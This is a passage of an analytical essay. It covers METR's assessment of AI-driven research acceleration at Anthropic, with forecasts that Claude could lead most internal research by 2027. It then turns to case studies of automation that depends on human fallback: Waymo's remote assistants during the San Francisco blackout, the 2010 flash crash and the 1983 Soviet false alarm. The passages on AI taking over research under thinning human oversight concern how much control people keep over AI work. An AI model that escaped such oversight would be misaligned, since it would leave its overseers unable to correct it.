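Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to

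labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A 2.83-fold increase in researchers' effective labour then speeds up research overall by a factor of 1.77. This could explain why Anthropic wrote in April that AI was still "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. Doubling that pace would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Code is an indirect measure, but the direct ones have become unreliable. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers were declining to join its controlled trials because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low. METR (2026) considers surveys of how much AI helps people a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because respondents struggle with complicated questions about quantities. In METR's 2025 trial, according to Kwa, developers thought AI had made them about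 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

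METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This happens on the first path, where a company that watches only for a model able to replace its researchers could fail to notice that a more adaptable successor is coming.

The most thorough investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

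The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models are important to this result. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated models from when most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models alone could suggest a single jump with the first Mythos model and otherwise unchanged progress, but he no longer finds that explanation tenable with the internal models included.

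The estimate is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

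METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. It would best show how close a new learning method is, so the public can see very little of the reasoning behind METR's judgment on that question.

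In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

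Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 9 November, the company judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it disclosed in a securities filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this disclosure on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the disclosure is a forecast about the company, while the earlier assessment is about a single model.

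### Faster progress and a new way to learn

None of this shows that Anthropic is close to a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. Better code, more practice problems and more efficient training can all raise benchmark scores without changing how models learn. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the gains may not carry over to messier work. A company could double its speed on this measure and still need thousands of examples for each new occupation.

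New methods sometimes appear and can have large effects. Epoch AI attributed the earlier acceleration in its measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that approach, so a rising index does not show whether AI did the research, or whether researchers found something new or refined what they had.

Crystallized skill is well suited to part of the search for a better learning method. An AI agent can train a small model on a fixed set of examples, count its errors, change the method and try again. The error count provides precise feedback, which current models learn from best. The results might not hold for a much larger model, though, and testing them at full size takes a lot of compute.

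Learning a trade is harder to study this way. If researchers want to know whether a system can learn a job over six months, the obvious experiment takes six months. They can test a thousand versions at once, but however fast their code is written, they can use the results to design a new version only twice a year. A realistic simulated workplace would shorten the experiment, if someone could build one. Researchers could also replay records of past work, but these show only the results of decisions people actually made. The time experiments take may therefore be the main limit on progress in learning on the job, the ability that models most clearly lack.

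### A short interval or a long one

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the doubling implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Capabilities grow through both larger training runs and better methods. If the two had been contributing equally, doubling the overall pace through better methods alone would require methods to improve three times as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because other causes may explain part of the acceleration. Improving methods takes both labour and compute. If these matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so a speedup of two to three times would require four to nine times as much labour.

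Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Suppose effective research labour had to double every year to maintain the old pace. At twice that pace, a company makes two years' worth of discoveries in one, so its labour has to grow at least fourfold each year. If hiring still only doubles the human workforce, AI has to supply a further doubling each year. Cotra therefore raises the estimate of AI's current boost to effective research labour to perhaps ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report.

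Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next twelve months. Forecasts have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the year's end.

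The data behind that extrapolation come from an internal review of research tasks. *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in September that Claude could lead about 26% of the work, up from zero in February, with people supervising and setting the general direction. This fits Drexler's picture of people guiding research from outside the loop, and Anthropic said that Claude never worked fully autonomously. But Claude probably took on the easiest tasks first, so the rest may take longer to automate. Those remaining tasks also limit the overall speedup. If AI does 90% of research a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process goes only about nine times faster.

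Much of what remains is research judgment, where the evidence is mixed. 智东西 reports a test based on records of real research, in which an Anthropic model's choice of the next step beat the human's 64% of the time. That is better than one would expect from a team of assistants. But choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic said people still selected problems, decided which results to trust and abandoned dead ends.

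Compute is the other main reason to expect a longer interval. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas. If both labour and research compute increase by a factor *K*, Greenblatt's formula gives

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

AI then accounts for only 55% of the increase. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with the other 20% unexplained. METR had ruled out growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that code no longer held them back and that only ideas and compute did.

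Tadepalli concedes that extra compute may get more expensive as a company buys more, which would leave AI with a larger share of the credit for the acceleration. If AI's share is smaller, the company would still be progressing twice as fast, but the forecast would change. An acceleration that depends on more chips and electricity cannot compound through software alone, and a government could slow it by restricting research compute. For now, the supply of compute is growing fast. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by itself multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6.

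The evidence that Anthropic has accelerated is fairly strong, but the evidence that the acceleration will compound is much weaker, since most of the public case rests on one year of one company's index. Even so, the interval before adaptable agents arrive could be too short to be of much use. In the optimists' scenario, businesses have to collect data and automate one occupation after another, which would take years. A tenfold speed-up over several years, the slow path in the "mostly crystallized" post, might produce adaptable agents before they finished.

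Several observations would help to tell the two cases apart:

| What to observe | If the interval is short | If it is long |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress for a given amount of research compute | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls back |
| Choice of research projects | Models pick projects that experts had rejected, and are often right | Models mostly carry out people's plans |
| Examples needed to learn an unfamiliar skill | Fall sharply with each generation | Fall slowly, even as benchmark scores rise |
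| Work whose results take months to judge | Improves along with coding | Lags well behind coding |

The first row tests for compounding. If AI's contribution to research stops growing, the pace should slow again within a few years as discoveries get harder. The third row is the most direct test of fluid intelligence, and outsiders could run it on released models by teaching them a procedure invented after their training ended. They would still be measuring the previous generation, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it.

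## Waymo's robotaxis and their human helpers

Until adaptable agents arrive, automated systems will encounter unfamiliar cases that somebody will have to settle. People who do this are called exception handlers. If the machines have only crystallized skill, these people have to supply the fluid intelligence.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, already works this way on public streets. Its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and a small staff in distant offices responds to the cars' requests for guidance.

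### How a car asks for help

Waymo's software does all the driving. When it encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote assistants, and one of them replies with information or advice, which the software can use or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the assistants do not continuously monitor the cars and that the service does not rely on remote drivers.

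Waymo gave more detail in a February letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating remote assistance. Markey's office published the letter in a file of company replies that begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo's assistants do anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They take seconds to answer on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before the answer arrives. In one example, an assistant proposed a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

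In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Half worked in the Philippines and half in the United States, where a specialist team dealt with collisions and the police. This ratio is a large part of robotaxis' appeal, because a conventional taxi company needs a driver in every car.

A car also has to do something while it waits for human help. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck that gets no reply will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. At a dark traffic light, Waymo's cars wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than Waymo claims. On the industry's scale, it would be level 3, which relies on a person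 to take over, rather than level 4, which can reach safety by itself.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo had prepared for traffic lights going dark. Its software treats them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes requests confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and the checks had worked well in smaller outages.

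Waymo gave a timeline in its response to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026). The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. Assistants took longer to reply, and some cars waited for them at intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to get its cars off the streets.

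The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says many of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Even if every stop had involved a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three quarters of the signals without stopping that long. The cars evidently could cross dark intersections, and the system failed where it relied on people.

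Still, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

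Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake could also have cut the cars off from their assistants, who can help only while the network works. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo's account of a backlog implies that many requests still got through, but after a bigger disaster they might not.

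### Why average demand is a poor guide

Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help or how many requests an assistant can answer in an hour, so this example uses invented request rates and answer times. The number of assistants is real, and the number of cars is close to the real one.

Suppose that on an ordinary day each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The cars then send an average of 50 requests a minute, and 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, only about three minutes in every thousand will bring more than 70 requests. Based on these figures, the company would seem to have plenty of staff.

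Now suppose the lights go out, and 800 cars in the affected area each need help after every four minutes of driving:

requests the assistants can answer: 70 × 60 = 4,200 an hour

requests from the cars: 800 × 15 = 12,000 an hour

The backlog levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests, so eventually the cars still moving send requests only as fast as the assistants can answer them. If the assistants answer 70 requests a minute and each car drives for four minutes between requests, that happens when 280 cars are moving. The other 520 are stopped in the street, for about seven and a half minutes at a time.

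The result depends heavily on how long an answer takes:

| Time an assistant spends on each request | Requests answered per hour | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 4,200 | 520 |
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 240 |
| 20 seconds | up to 12,600 | about 60, each for roughly 20 seconds |

An outsider would need the real figures to judge how close Waymo is to the first row. Senator Edward J. Markey asked for them in February. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the investigation, found that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo wrote to Markey that requests per mile have fallen over time, that the raw number is not very informative because cars resolve most requests themselves, and that publishing it would help competitors. The second point is a fair defence of the cars' everyday driving, but it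 doesn't help anyone estimate what happens when the cars can't resolve their requests and wait, as on 20 December. Waymo also withheld the number of stopped cars at first as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and then released it three weeks later.

The example is optimistic in assuming that every answer gets a car moving. In the blackout, some robotaxis blocked others, so answering the second car in a line didn't help until the first had moved. Smith suspects that many companies manage their request queues badly, and that poor queueing can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

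The manager's calculation is wrong because exceptions aren't always independent. Flat tyres and double-parked vans are roughly independent, but a blackout, a storm or a street festival gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. A company that staffs for the average, or even for the busiest hour of a normal month, will have far too few people when that happens.

Waymo's remedies mostly reduce how often its cars need human help. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and the company can mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told San Francisco's supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Company representatives would not tell the supervisors when Waymo would increase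 its capacity to respond.

This is a sensible repair, and the kind of fleet-wide learning that Drexler admired. People diagnosed the problem once, and every car can now cross a dark intersection more decisively. But the repair works only for blackouts. It also removes a human check, so if the software misjudges a dark intersection during the next outage, a person is less likely to correct it.

### The ironies of automation

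Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

The people then lose the practice that would prepare them for the work, and after years of watching a machine, even an experienced operator may no longer be good at running the plant. When the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual and calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have done so. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in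 training, because their operators get the least practice.

People are also bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a computer makes decisions faster or better than a person could, the person can't check them properly either.

Waymo's system avoids some of this. Its assistants do not have to watch a screen for mistakes, because the cars alert them. They also get plenty of practice, because each receives questions from thousands of cars and may see more odd situations in a month than an ordinary driver sees in years. Waymo trains them on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. But answering short questions about obstacles, even thousands of them, gives them no practice in managing a citywide emergency.

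Waymo's assistants also have only seconds to understand a situation, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge described arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shifts to get a feel for the process. In one case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, a robotaxi relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Markey's office cites this case against the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. The case suggests a general weakness in having the car make the final decision. A car asks for help when it is unsure, so it may not be able to judge the answer well.

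Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared the doctors' non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

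| | Colonoscopies without AI | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of it. If the effect is real, it is worrying partly because these doctors were still practising. They performed every procedure themselves, and the AI only pointed out places to look. Remote assistants have handed over much more of the driving, although most presumably still drive their own cars.

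### Freeways, police and floods

Waymo's human assistants rely on the car to detect when it needs help. During 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly got into situations where they apparently did not detect that they needed it.

Dent (2026), in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, reports that in June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed. The problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder of a freeway to try to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic.

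California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Before its cars can return, Waymo must prove they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company replied that the incidents at the construction site had involved no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but continued testing there with a trained specialist in the car. This was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

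On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would usually assume that the officer was still there. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

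A software update does not always fix the problem. In late 2025, Waymo released one to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations that federal regulators know of happened after the update, so they are investigating whether it failed.

On 18 November a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the only lanes that other drivers could still use. The company suspended its Bay Area service that day. When forecasters predicted more storms and very high tides for the following week, it suspended the service in advance, from 4 a.m. on 23 November (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Waymo seems to have learned something from the blackout, when it didn't suspend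 service until nearly an hour after requests surged.

### Does human fallback last?

Waymo's everyday safety record is very good. The company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It told the supervisors that the reduction was 88% in San Francisco, and by September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes overall. A city that banned robotaxis because of the blackout would probably have more people badly hurt on its roads. But these figures only cover crashes, so they leave out the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. They also average over millions of ordinary trips, whereas failures to handle exceptions are concentrated on a few bad days.

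Growth makes those days harder to staff for. In the invented example, each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. Suppose the company wants enough assistants to keep up in all but about three minutes in a thousand. A small fleet needs many assistants per car because two or three requests can easily coincide. In a large fleet, random ups and downs in requests cancel out, so the company needs fewer assistants per car.

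| | 30 cars | 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants needed on an ordinary day | 3 | 70 |
| Cars per assistant | 10 | 43 |
| Requests per minute if every car needs help every four minutes | 7.5 | 750 |
| Demand compared with what the assistants can answer | 2.5 times | 10.7 times |

The larger fleet gives equally good service on an ordinary day with a quarter of the staff per car, but it copes much worse with a fleet-wide emergency. Better software has the same effect as growth, because a company whose cars need help less often will employ fewer people to provide it. Waymo told Markey that it expects requests per mile to keep falling and that its staffing will change accordingly.

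Waymo operates in 15 cities, so during a local blackout the assistants for the other 14 are free to help. A faulty software update could still affect every city at once. The company could also train other employees as reserves, or limit the number of cars in an area to what its assistants could handle in an emergency. Both measures cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to skip them unless a regulator requires them.

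Robotaxis can also stop work, which many automated systems cannot do. Suspending a taxi service for a stormy week is inconvenient, but a hospital or a benefits office cannot close until conditions become familiar again. Human judgment works best when there is time to use it and one person can settle the whole matter, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile alarm to be false in 1983. He could not have given each alarm the same thought if 12,000 had arrived every hour.

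Even when robotaxis stop, a city still needs people who can drive. During the blackout, San Francisco resident Tyler Cervini needed to get to the airport and found five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. He called an Uber, and its driver swerved between them to pick him up. If robotaxis replace most drivers for hire, a city will have fewer people to call on when the cars stop. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, had recommended studying how the loss of skills and labour could affect evacuations. Remote assistants cannot make up for the lost drivers, because the assistants are few and do not drive the cars.

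## The 2010 flash crash and the 1983 Soviet missile alarm

When Waymo's cars met conditions they could not handle, many stopped, and the main result was a traffic jam. Brittle automation could do much more harm in a system that moves faster or controls something more destructive. The 2010 flash crash in financial markets and the 1983 alarm in a Soviet missile-warning bunker involved far simpler programs than today's AI. None of these programs schemed, and most did what their designers intended.

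### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account of the day and adds an analysis of the trading records.

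The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

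This rule makes sense in a normal market, where heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the fund's contracts. These firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. In a later version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order. Each resale added to the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

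A simplified model shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands *n* times, counting the fund's own sale, before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. Total volume *V* then settles where

*V* = *B* + 0.09*nV*, so *V* = *B* / (1 − 0.09*n*)

If every contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, the fund's selling raises trading volume by about 10%. If each contract changes hands six times, volume more than doubles, and if each changes hands ten times, volume rises tenfold. At twelve times, volume keeps growing, and the program sells faster and faster until it has sold everything.

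Other sellers also added to the volume, which was nearly eight times as high per minute as earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, a pace that would have completed the whole order in under half an hour. With an eighth of the volume, the same rule would have taken nearly four hours to complete the order.

Several kinds of automated trading did their jobs and made the fall worse:

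| Program or order | Its job | What it did that afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's selling program | Sell a fixed share of trading volume | Sold faster as volume rose, although buyers were disappearing |
| High-frequency traders' programs | React first and hold little | Used up the last good offers to buy, and sold off their own holdings as prices fell |
| Arbitrage trades | Profit from gaps between the E-mini and the underlying shares | Bought E-minis and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market |
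| Stop-loss orders | Sell a customer's shares if the price drops to a set level | Sold when hardly anyone was buying |

By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen by 5.1%, and outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The last six index points of the fall took about five milliseconds, far too fast for a person to react.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then paused the market for five seconds. The exchange had set it to trigger when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. The exchange then set a new price by auction. Prices stabilised, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders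 time to supply the missing orders. The company has an interest in defending its safeguard, but the timing supports its explanation, and Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses of this kind.

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

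Researchers still dispute how much blame each party deserves. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They also found that these traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. Their habit of buying the last few contracts at a given price slightly speeds up price changes that were coming anyway on a calm day, but it deepens a fall when the market is under stress. The crash is a good example of brittleness because the programs kept trading as usual in a market that had changed.

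The market data firm Nanex disputed the fund's role, arguing that the fund's program only placed orders that waited for buyers. Other researchers found that half of the program's orders were for immediate sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said that "there was no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), he pointed to worrying economic news from Europe, a shortage of buyers, the selling program and the links between markets.

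### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to decide whether the alarm was real.

The 1983 alarm came from a satellite system called Oko, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Its designers had tried to prevent false alarms by having the satellites watch the American missile fields from the side, across the edge of the Earth. From there a rising missile stands out against black space, and the atmosphere absorbs much of the sunlight that clouds reflect. But this angle probably caused the 1983 alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the Sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite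 were in line at that moment. If there were high clouds over the base, they could have reflected a burst of sunlight into the sensor that looked like the light from a missile's exhaust.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. However, the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) lists Petrov's other reasons. An attack out of the blue seemed unlikely, a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and the system was new and known to give false alarms. Petrov used knowledge of war and politics that the detection program lacked. But a simple rule that every alarm needs visual confirmation would have led to the same answer, so not all of his judgment required fluid intelligence.

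In the popular version of the story, which the Arms Control Association repeats in part, Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. It often ends with him saving the world. According to Podvig, the alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov then reported that he believed it was false. Several steps still lay between the alarm and a launch:

1. The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces would assess the alarm.
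2. The General Staff's command centre would validate it and call the country's political and military leaders.
3. The leaders would have to agree to send a preliminary command. Without it, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
4. The General Staff would wait for confirmation of an attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it.

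Podvig found no evidence that the higher command posts were prepared to treat the alarm as a real attack, and thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and operators knew the system was unreliable. Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, but they would probably have reached it anyway.

The Soviet Union could wait because its planners expected enough missiles to survive a first strike. They had considered and rejected launching as soon as a warning arrived.

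### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

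The market in 2010 had both properties. Podvig thinks Soviet nuclear command did too, but waiting for explosions gave it a lot of slack just before the irreversible step.

According to Perrow, organisations that run such technologies face a dilemma. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict procedures because it leaves no time to improvise. Safety measures can also create new ways to fail. On 9 November 1979, someone at an American command centre in Colorado mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack. The computers treated it as real, and missile crews began preparing to launch.

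Perrow's best-known critics were researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run fast, complicated operations with very few accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even junior staff can halt an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found enough close calls to side with Perrow, although none had led to war.

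The 1979 alarm shows why the debate is hard to settle. Perrow's supporters can point to the tape, while their critics can point to the standard procedure of having American leaders check raw satellite data, which showed no launches. Perrow's theory also gives no probabilities, and it is easier to call a system too complex after it has failed. The theory is therefore more useful for finding dangerous systems than for predicting how often they will fail.

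Perrow's dilemma is a problem for the claim that automation is safer without fluid intelligence. The dilemma arises partly because people improvise slowly, whereas an adaptable AI might improvise in milliseconds. Crystallized AI speeds up the routine steps, which tightens the coupling, but adds little ability to handle surprises.

### Ten systems and ten copies

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces a false order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one division obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. Thirty copies of one program, given the same information, would probably all have obeyed or all have refused.

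Suppose ten power companies use AI to handle emergencies, and an unfamiliar kind of emergency affects all of them at once. Each system has a 1% chance of mishandling it.

| | Ten independent systems | Ten copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per emergency | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

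The copies would probably have the better record for years, since 99 emergencies in 100 would pass without any failure. But when the copies did fail, they would all fail together, and no company could help the others. With independent systems, nine working companies can usually help the one whose system has failed.

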